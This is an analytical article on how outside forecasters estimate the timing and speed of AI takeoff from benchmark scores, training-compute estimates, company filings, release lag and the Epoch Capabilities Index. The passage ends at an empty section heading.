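# Forecasting the timing and speed of AI takeoff from outside the labs

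## What is being forecast, and what the labs keep to themselves

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. The idea rests on a feedback loop in which AI systems that do AI research help build better AI systems, which then do the research even faster. Researchers disagree about when this loop will begin and whether it would then take months or decades.

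The leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, hold the best evidence on the timing and speed of takeoff and publish little of it. Outside forecasters rely on benchmark scores (results on standard sets of questions or tasks), estimates of computing power, the documents released with new models, and occasional reviews by people to whom a lab has given access. Much of this work comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do unaided; Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public data on models and the computing power behind them; and the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*.

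### When takeoff starts and how long it lasts

The timing of takeoff is the date it starts, and its speed is how long it lasts. A forecaster can expect takeoff to start early and proceed slowly, or to start late and proceed abruptly, and evidence about the date may be little help in estimating the duration. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) bases its dates mainly on the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can finish. Its estimates of speed depend instead on how fast AI acquires "research taste" (skill at choosing directions and learning from experiments) and how fast new ideas become harder to find. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, trusts it less on speed than on dates. At the end of 2025, he expected 2026 to bring little evidence about speed and thought that disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more than the value of any parameter.

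Timing and speed may still be connected. In the model's simulations, a takeoff that starts early tends to be fast, because some of the same parameters affect both. Kokotajlo is not sure this is right, and suggests that a takeoff that starts late might be faster because so much computing hardware would have accumulated by then.

"Artificial general intelligence" is too loose a term to put a date on, so forecasters use narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder (AC) as an AI for which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model behind the forecasts uses a stricter definition, which requires that an AC running on 5% of a present-day lab's computing power, with no human coders, keep the work going as fast as the human coders would without AI.

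A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) must pass the same coding test and also have research taste. Using 1% of the lab's computing power, it must choose and interpret experiments as well as a research staff whose members were all as good as the lab's best researcher. A SAR could therefore fully automate AI research and development.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. To qualify in the AI Futures Project's thought experiment, an AI must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It needs to handle only a tenth of those jobs at a time, whichever tenth is chosen, using half the country's AI computing power. The model places superintelligence beyond TED-AI, at the point where AI's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans'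 lead over the median professional.

AC and SAR are defined in terms of a lab replacing its staff with AI. No lab is likely to make such a clean swap, and outsiders could not observe it. A lab could also pass either milestone with an unreleased model. Forecasters therefore need an observable quantity that tracks progress towards these milestones, and the most direct candidate is how much AI already speeds up the people who build it.

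### Three kinds of speed-up

Coding uplift is how much faster AI makes programming. Labour uplift is how much faster AI makes all the work of a lab's staff, including meetings and thinking. Progress speed-up is how much faster the models themselves improve. These can differ widely. In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt (2026) estimated that AI sped up engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.6 times in April 2026, but overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times. Overall progress sped up less because engineering is only part of the staff's work, and staff work is only one input to better algorithms, along with computing power for experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more spending on data.

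Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts this chain into a formula, in which the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45. If staff work four times as fast and compute stays the same, algorithmic progress runs at 4^0.55, or about 2.15 times its old rate. Algorithms supply about two thirds of all progress and larger training runs one third, so overall progress runs at 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times its old rate. The exponents are guesses. Redwood finds any labour exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and over that range the same fourfold uplift makes overall progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast.

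Estimates differ on how much labour uplift would double the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research gets about 5.3 times from its formula and reads the AI Futures Project's model as requiring about 8. METR (2026), in a July note on uplift at Anthropic, guesses 3.5 times for a doubling of "overall R&D uplift". Redwood's exponents also give 3.5 if one leaves out the third of progress that comes from larger training runs, so the two estimates may differ only in what they count. Anthropic's own estimate is much higher. In the document published with its model Claude Mythos Preview, it reported a productivity uplift of about four times and estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times that. Redwood is very sceptical of that estimate.

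Estimates of how much AI speeds up engineers depend heavily on how the question is worded. If engineers are asked how much longer their present work would take without AI, Greenblatt estimates that the answer might be 3 to 20 times. But they have moved towards tasks that AI does well, including some they would never have bothered with before. His figure of 1.6 comes from asking how much faster people would have to work without AI to be willing to give it up. Redwood Research complains that Anthropic published its fourfold figure without making clear which of these measures it meant. Redwood's own guess for the same model was 1.55.

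### What a release paper contains

A release paper is any document that a lab publishes with a model: a system card, a model card, a technical report or a launch post. A closed lab, which sells access to its models but does not release the trained weights, normally includes benchmark scores, safety test results and some account of outside testing. It normally leaves out the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training), the make-up of the data, the reinforcement learning methods, failed runs and the scores of unreleased models. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tend to say more about training.

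METR could list what outside forecasters are missing because Anthropic let it see some of that material in the autumn of 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the list (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI improving itself in a loop). It includes measurements from the early and the reinforcement-learning stages of training, the compute used in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts of a future model's results. Little of this reached the public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

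The usual reason for secrecy is plausible, since a rival could learn what works from a training recipe and what to avoid from a failed run. But secrecy also hides the details that forecasters most want to check. Anthropic said that the gains in Mythos Preview came from human research, not AI assistance. According to the system card, as quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the company's most direct evidence for this was also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details were "research-sensitive". Outside reviewers received more detail, but everyone else has to take the company's word on whether the feedback loop had begun.

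Outsiders can sometimes estimate a model's training compute when the lab doesn't publish it. Epoch AI calculates it from the model's size and data, or from the hardware and the length of the training run, where developers disclose them. Otherwise it often estimates compute from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. Forecasters who then use these estimates to explain the scores are reasoning in a circle. Epoch's mid-2025 list of the largest models gives no compute figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

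### What the law makes labs publish

Disclosure laws do not change this much. *California SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Before or when they deploy a new model, these developers must publish a transparency report that gives its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and add to the report summaries of their assessments of that risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not require developers to disclose how much compute they used, what data they trained on or how they trained the model. They may redact trade secrets if they describe and justify the redaction as far as secrecy allows.

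The statute covers models that a lab uses only internally, but it gives the public little information about them. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Those summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. Developers must publish a transparency report only when they deploy a model, which the statute defines as making it available to a third party for purposes other than development or evaluation. A lab can therefore use a new model for its own research for months before it has to publish a report on it.

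New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026), large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These duties concern risk management and do not require developers to publish training recipes.

### An audit of the public record

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones from public data but ended up auditing the data instead. Costa, the sole author, picked the sample himself. It covers 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events, such as releases, results and corrections, up to 12 August 2026. He wanted to relate training compute to METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate (here 50%). A forecaster could then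 project compute forward to estimate when a milestone would be reached. Estimating the relation requires systems for which both numbers exist.

| | Closed systems | Open-weight systems |
|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 27 | 35 |
| With a training-compute estimate | 8 | 35 |
| With a METR time horizon | 26 | 0 |
| With both | 7 | 0 |

Only seven systems have both a compute figure and a test score. Compute is missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample, so the gap is widest where forecasters most need the data. They also can't treat the missing values as random, because whether a figure exists depends on who built the model, when, and how open the company is. Forecasters could not use a line through the seven points to separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms, better data or a change in the test, even though the line would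 look smooth enough.

The zero for open-weight systems reflects Costa's sample, since he used only the current version of METR's measure, Time Horizon 1.1, and his own selection of systems. The update log of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records measurements of several open-weight models in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. A wider search might therefore find a few more pairs, though they would not help with the closed models at the frontier.

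Changes in the benchmarks cause a second problem. Costa took seven models that METR had measured with both Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1 and compared the results on a logarithmic scale. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies every score by the same amount and leaves the growth rate unchanged. He found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At 1.206, a horizon that doubles every 5.5 months under the old version doubles every 4.6 months under the new one, with no change in the models. When the AI Futures Project moved to version 1.1 in early 2026, its two forecasters cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Their reasons included the faster trend under the new version, strong results from new models and a closer analysis of the old data. Some of the revision probably came from the change of version, although version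 1.1 may well be the better measure.

Seven models are too few to show how large the distortion is. Costa calculates that comparisons this small reliably detect only distortions of about 25% or more, and that detecting one of 10% would take 23 to 31 models measured both ways. The choice of scale can matter just as much. For six models that took both MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the slope is 0.98 on one standard scale for percentages and 1.98 on a plain logarithmic scale. The two exams differ in content, so this comparison is a stress test and doesn't prove that either is faulty.

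The record also depends heavily on one source, METR, which supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit (73%). By a standard index of concentration, this is equivalent to having fewer than two equally weighted sources. A flaw in METR's task set would affect all 52 results, so they cannot count as independent confirmations of one another.

Costa asks forecasters to state which version of a benchmark they use, how they link it to earlier versions, how they treat missing data and how far their sources depend on each other. He also asks them to test their method against past data. He does not conclude that forecasting is impossible, and he grants that forecasters can use release dates alone, without compute figures. This avoids the missing data, but it assumes that compute and everything else behind progress will keep growing as before. It also makes the forecast depend on when labs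 choose to release.

### What release lag does to a trend

Outsiders can measure only the public frontier, the best model that anyone outside can test. The internal frontier is the best model a lab has, released or not. Between them lies the release lag, the time from a lab having a model to outsiders being able to measure it. Write S(t) for the internal score at time t, P(t) for the public score and L for the lag. Then

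P(t) = S(t − L)

and, if the lag itself changes over time, the slope that outsiders see is

P′(t) = S′(t − L) × (1 − L′)

where L′ is the rate at which the lag grows, in months per month.

If the lag is constant, L′ is zero and the public curve is the internal curve shifted L months to the right. A steady trend has the same slope in both, so outsiders are right about its pace even though their view of the level is out of date. If the internal pace changes, they learn of it L months late.

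A growing lag makes a lab's progress look slower from outside. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the recent slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI fits from many benchmarks, at 28.8 points a year. If a lab's internal score rises by about that much, 29 points a year, and the lag grows from two months to five over a year, then L′ is 3/12, or 0.25, and outsiders see 29 × 0.75, or about 22 points a year. This matches the change in the gap between the internal and public scores, which grows from about 5 points to about 12 over the year. Under the same lag, a time horizon that doubles every four months inside the lab would seem to double every 5.3 months.

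The old level and the flattened slope both push an outsider's forecast date later. Suppose that at the end of that year an outsider asks when AI will stand 29 points above the lab's best current model. The true answer is twelve months, but the outsider starts 12 points too low and projects 22 points a year, which gives about 23 months. A shrinking lag makes the slope look steeper instead. If the lag fell from five months to two, the same steady progress would look like 36 points a year, and outsiders might announce an acceleration that had not happened. Actual lags lengthen between releases and drop at each one, so the formula holds for the average over several releases but is of little use for any single launch.

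Claude Mythos Preview shows how long the lag can be and how hard it is to measure. METR tested an early version in March 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced the model but, because of its hacking ability, limited access to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing software. METR added the model's time horizon to its public chart on 8 May. On 9 June Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general release ("Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5"). The lag from METR's test was therefore around two months for readers of its chart and around three for people who wanted to try such a model. Both figures are minimums, because the model existed before METR tested it.

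Epoch AI distinguishes the early internal checkpoint from a much stronger April version, which the Glasswing organisations received. The entry on METR's chart, labelled "early", appeared in May and described a weaker model than the one those organisations had already been using for a month.

Measuring a model can take even longer, or never happen. METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation, publishes results only once the model is public, and does not promise to cover every release. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon.

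In principle, outsiders could correct for this by dividing the slope they see by 1 − L′. But they would need to know the lag, and labs that don't disclose a model don't disclose when they built it either. Anthropic's disclosures to METR in autumn 2026 filled in some of the missing data points. Mowshowitz notes that including the unreleased models made it much harder to argue that the pace had not changed.

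## Estimating training compute from chips, power and spending

Outsiders can estimate training compute from satellite images of a lab's data centre, information about its power supply, and what the lab and its suppliers tell investors. This evidence is sometimes available long before a model comes out, because a lab can keep the model secret for months but the data centre is hard to hide. Forecasters want these estimates because bigger training runs have produced a good part of past progress, and because the same chips limit how many experiments a lab can run.

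### The formula and its inputs

The estimate is a product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × duration

Peak speed is the most operations one chip can do in a second. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak the run achieves on average. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. If the duration is in seconds, the result is in FLOP.

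GPT-4's training compute is easy to estimate because details of its training leaked. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest that OpenAI trained it on around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at peak speed, so 25,000 of them would do 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 95 days at that speed. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about a third.

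For later models, outsiders have had to estimate the inputs from partial information. They can use power to estimate the number of chips, since a chip's specifications show how much electricity it needs. OpenAI has disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres by year, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes how the group converts those figures into computing capacity. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI converted 1.9 gigawatts into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that succeeded the A100, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Its estimate for Google DeepMind is less precise, at 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other AI products.

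These totals cover all of a lab's chips, so they give only an upper limit on any one training run. The size of a single site gives another. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do around 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in the time GPT-4 took, or roughly 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in total. Labs stay well below these limits because they also need chips for customers and experiments. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would probably have used half of OpenAI's chips for three months in 2025, which he called "pretty irresponsible".

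### Working through GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 without disclosing its training compute. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from satellite images of a Microsoft cluster in Goodyear, Arizona, and from another group's estimate. It estimated that training probably ran from May to September 2024. The low and high figures below for chips and duration are Epoch's 10th and 90th percentiles. The other figures are calculated with the formula, using a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second for an H100 and an assumed utilisation of 35%.

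| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Duration | 90 days | 165 days |
| Operations per second achieved | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

The high figure is nearly five times the low one. This gap slightly overstates the uncertainty from these two inputs, because they are unlikely to both be at the low end or both at the high end. If their errors are independent, an 80% range is about 1.3 × 10²⁶ to 4.0 × 10²⁶, a factor of three.

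Uncertainty about utilisation widens the range further. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Their figures are for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, so 15% is probably too pessimistic for OpenAI. Using 15% would cut the low estimate for GPT-4.5 to 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The peak speed is also uncertain, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. Denain and Wu raise the peak by about half for a developer that trains with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers.

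An estimate can also start from money. Rearranging the formula gives

training compute = (spending ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

At $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilisation, a dollar buys about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, and $100 million buys 6.3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI allows for prices between $1.50 and $3. With its ranges for the number of chips and the length of the run, it estimates that GPT-4.5's final run cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion.

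Epoch AI also estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known, and reads off the compute for the new model. It then takes the median across benchmarks. For GPT-4.5 this gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, little more than a quarter of the middle of the chip-based range. To get a chip-based estimate that low, one would have to assume the smallest cluster, the shortest run and a utilisation of only 21%.

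The chip-based figure deserves more weight here because the benchmark method assumes that a model gets a normal return on its compute, so it underestimates the compute used for a model that disappoints. GPT-4.5 was widely seen as a disappointment, and You believes that OpenAI itself thought it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

### Did GPT-5 use less?

OpenAI had trained each new numbered generation of GPT with around 100 times more compute than the last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke this pattern. Until late 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. Labs then made post-training far more productive by teaching models to reason at length before answering. Epoch roughly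 estimates that a model trained this way could match an older one while using a tenth of the pre-training compute.

In a hypothetical example from Epoch, a lab spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, it could achieve the same overall performance while spending only $20 million on pre-training and the same amount on post-training.

This explains why OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it chose to. Applying the same methods to GPT-4.5 might have produced an even better model. Epoch argues that OpenAI lacked the time. Reinforcement learning on a larger model is slower and needs more experiments, good training tasks take time to design, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. In Epoch's view, OpenAI therefore took a smaller model and scaled up its post-training as far as it could before the release.

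Epoch AI's median estimate for GPT-5 is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch assumes that reinforcement learning added between 10% and 200% of the pre-training compute, and the total depends largely on where in this wide range the true value falls. For example, if pre-training took 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, adding 45% for reinforcement learning gives roughly Epoch's median.

| Compute added by reinforcement learning, relative to pre-training | Total FLOP | Share of the total from reinforcement learning |
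|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 9% |
| 45% | 5.1 × 10²⁵ | 31% |
| 100% | 7.0 × 10²⁵ | 50% |
| 200% | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | 67% |

The total varies by a factor of 2.7 for the same pre-trained model. Even the highest figure is just below the low chip-based estimate for GPT-4.5, so Epoch's conclusion holds on these numbers. If pre-training took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, however, the top of the range would be 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the two models' ranges would overlap. The conclusion also depends on the chip-based estimate for GPT-4.5. With the benchmark-based estimate instead, GPT-5 would be the larger run if reinforcement learning added more than about 83% to its pre-training compute.

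### Checking the forecast for GPT-6

Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. It expected post-training compute to soon rival pre-training compute, after which increasing it further would require a larger total training budget. OpenAI was also about to get many more chips, including those at its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. In September 2025, Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but acknowledged that a shortage of good data or training tasks could prove it wrong.

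OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes it as OpenAI's largest training project so far. Aidan Clark, an OpenAI vice-president of research, said that more than 100,000 GPUs (the type of chip used for training) at the Texas site were used for its pre-training. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview that the company had never trained on so many before (卜, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*).

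The forecast was almost certainly right, although OpenAI gave a chip count and no FLOP figure. At 35% utilisation, 100,000 chips only as fast as H100s would reach the middle estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute in 77 days. The same number of the newer Blackwell chips planned for Abilene, which peak at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach it in 31 days and the top of the range in 66 days.

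You's own prediction is harder to settle. He told Transformer in 2025 that he expected no new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. On the same assumptions, 100,000 Blackwell chips would perform that much compute in about 19 weeks. OpenAI may therefore have reached 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027, but it has not said how long the run lasted or how many more than 100,000 chips it used.

A four-month run would use about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 43 times what GPT-4 used three and a half years earlier, or growth of about three times a year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimated that the largest training runs were growing 4.6 times a year and, in its median scenario, projected that trend to 2030. Growth at that rate from GPT-4 would have reached around 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. Astra may not have been the world's largest run, and the four months are a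 guess, but a forecaster who applied the industry trend to OpenAI would probably have overestimated Astra's compute.

### Most research compute goes elsewhere

The final training run, which produces the model a lab releases, accounts for a small part of the lab's research spending. Before that run, the lab runs experiments at various sizes, generates synthetic data and trains models it never releases.

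Epoch AI estimated the split for OpenAI in 2024 from financial documents that journalists had seen. These listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed this meant two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion, for a total of $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, a period chosen to allow for the delay between training and release. The documents dated from September 2024, so their figures for the last months of the year were projections.

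Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, later provided a check. Both disclosed their research spending on compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Because both also publish most of their models, Denain and Wu could estimate how much they spent on the final training runs.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
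| Research compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |

Each company spent at least three quarters of the money on something other than final runs. The differences between the companies are less reliable. MiniMax fits the idea that a company following the leaders needs fewer experiments and so spends a larger share on final runs, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share for final runs would fall to about 12%, though that is too low because the research spending still includes work on those models.

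These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations, because experiments leave chips idle more often, between jobs or after failures. If experiments ran at half the utilisation of final runs, final runs that took 10% of the spending would perform 18% of the operations.

The distinction matters for takeoff because better algorithms come largely from experiments. In Redwood Research's formula, experiment compute has almost as large an exponent as labour. The size of the final training run can be a misleading guide to experiment compute. OpenAI's final run probably shrank with GPT-5, but its spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

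### What company accounts now add

Spending has since grown far beyond these amounts. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI started from a higher level and had committed about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI.

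At $2 an hour, $10 billion would rent about 2.3 million H100s for a quarter, or between 1.5 and 3 million over Epoch's range of prices. Much of that capacity serves customers, so to estimate spending on training runs, an outsider has to guess how much of the total goes to research and how much of the research money goes to final runs. If research gets 30% to 70% of the total, and final runs get 10% to 23% of the research money, quarterly spending on final runs could be between $0.3 billion and $1.6 billion. That range is about fivefold, as it was for GPT-4.5, even though the starting figure is much more certain.

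Stock-market filings have made that starting figure more reliable. Outsiders previously relied on leaked projections for Anthropic, and Epoch AI based its breakdown of the company's 2025 spending on reports in *The Information*. Anthropic published a prospectus in October 2026 and listed its shares in November, so it must now report its results regularly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as showing compute commitments of roughly $800 billion. The prospectus also covers revenue, which some forecasters use as separate evidence.

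A supplier's filing can be just as informative. SpaceX disclosed in May 2026 that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for access to its Colossus data centres, the investment site inter.capital reports. The deal covers all of Colossus 1, with around 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, according to Clawdbytes (2026), an automated summary of an Epoch AI article. At $2 an hour each, the monthly payment would rent about 860,000 H100s, so either Anthropic gets a large part of Colossus 2 or it pays well above that price. This commitment is weaker evidence than actual spending, because either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice.

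Commitments do help with forecasting, because they show what labs expect to have in later years. They also show a limit on growth. The large cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, while the leading labs' compute has grown much faster. The labs can sustain that for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. According to the same summary, continuing fourfold growth after that would require total capital spending to more than double every year from about $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch considers this unsustainable unless AI greatly speeds up the economy. A forecast that extends the recent growth in compute therefore already assumes some of the economic effect of takeoff.

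### What the estimates cannot separate

Satellite images and financial accounts can't show how a lab divides its chips between pre-training and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but doesn't give the size of each.

The same chips and spending can produce quite different compute totals, depending on how training time is split between pre-training and reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, a model spends most of its time generating attempts at tasks, which uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5% to 20% for this stage in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix, which suggests how little outsiders know about it. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running for 120 days would do 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations if it spent all of that time on pre-training at 35%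 utilisation. If it spent half the time on reinforcement learning at 5% utilisation and the rest on pre-training, it would do 2.1 × 10²⁶, of which reinforcement learning would contribute an eighth. There is also no agreed way to count synthetic data. Epoch AI points out that if a large model writes training material for a smaller one, some of the large model's compute arguably belongs in the smaller one's total.

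A FLOP count also leaves out better algorithms. Effective compute includes them by treating a more efficient method as extra compute, but it can't be calculated from a chip count alone. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Astra as "lightly looped", meaning that it passes information through some of the same layers more than once. If so, part of its improvement may come from the design, and a chip count can't show how much. xAI's Grok 4 shows that the error can be large. Its final run cost around $500 million by Epoch's estimate, yet Transformer reports that testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Both Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 would have ranked above GPT-5 on training compute alone.

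## Combining benchmark scores into one measure of progress

Forecasters use compute to measure what goes into a model, and mostly use benchmarks to measure its capabilities. Any single benchmark is useful for only a few years, so Epoch AI combines dozens of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts old and new models on one scale.

### Why one benchmark is not enough

A benchmark saturates when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

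Coding tests are also becoming worse at separating the top models. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared 34 models released up to March 2026. The five highest scorers on SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real software bugs, were within 1.3 percentage points of each other. The same five were 9.1 points apart on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

Benchmarks can also leak. If the questions and answers are on the web, a later model may train on them, and its score then partly measures memory. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test without having seen the answers, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions. It gets that fifth right and 60% of the rest, so it scores 68%.

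Labs also choose which tests to report and how to run them. Most frontier scores come from the labs themselves, as Amin notes, and independent checks follow weeks or months later. The way a test is run can affect the score more than the model does. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and got about 33%. The same model scored 62.2% with the best public scaffold.

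### The mathematics of the index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind the ECI. Each AI model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A steep slope means that scores go from near zero to near perfect over a small range of capability, as they would if all the questions were about equally hard.

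The method can compare models that took different tests, as long as other models link those tests. In this invented example, the newer model is the link.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | not taken |
| Newer model | 88% | 27% |

If the easy test has a difficulty of 0 and both tests have a slope of 1, the older model has a capability of 0. The newer model's capability is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. It scored 27% on the hard test, and ln(0.27/0.73) is about −1, so that test's difficulty is 3. The older model would score σ(−3) on it, or about 5%. If a third model takes only the hard test and scores 50%, its capability is 3, which puts it three units above the older model even though the two have no test in common.

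That answer depends on the assumed slope. If the hard test had a slope of 2, its difficulty and the third model's capability would both be 2.5. One score can't determine both slope and difficulty, so the method needs many models scored on several of the same tests. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and left out any model with three or fewer results. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted all the scores at once, with a small penalty on extreme values.

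The scale has no natural zero or unit, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does halving them all and doubling every slope. The paper fixes the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1.

The S-curve also shows why saturated tests provide so little information. With a slope of 1, going from 50% to 51% takes 0.04 units of capability, while going from 98% to 99% takes 0.70. Near the ceiling, a few faulty questions can therefore hide a large difference between models. Contamination also distorts the scale. If memorised answers raised a score from 60% to 68%, they would add 0.35 units to a capability estimate based on that test alone. The index dilutes an error in one benchmark, but it can't correct for contamination in many of them.

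A single number also hides what a model is good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. This is a problem for forecasting takeoff. Coding probably matters much more than image skills for automating AI research, so two models with the same ECI could differ considerably in how much they help a lab.

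### What the current index covers

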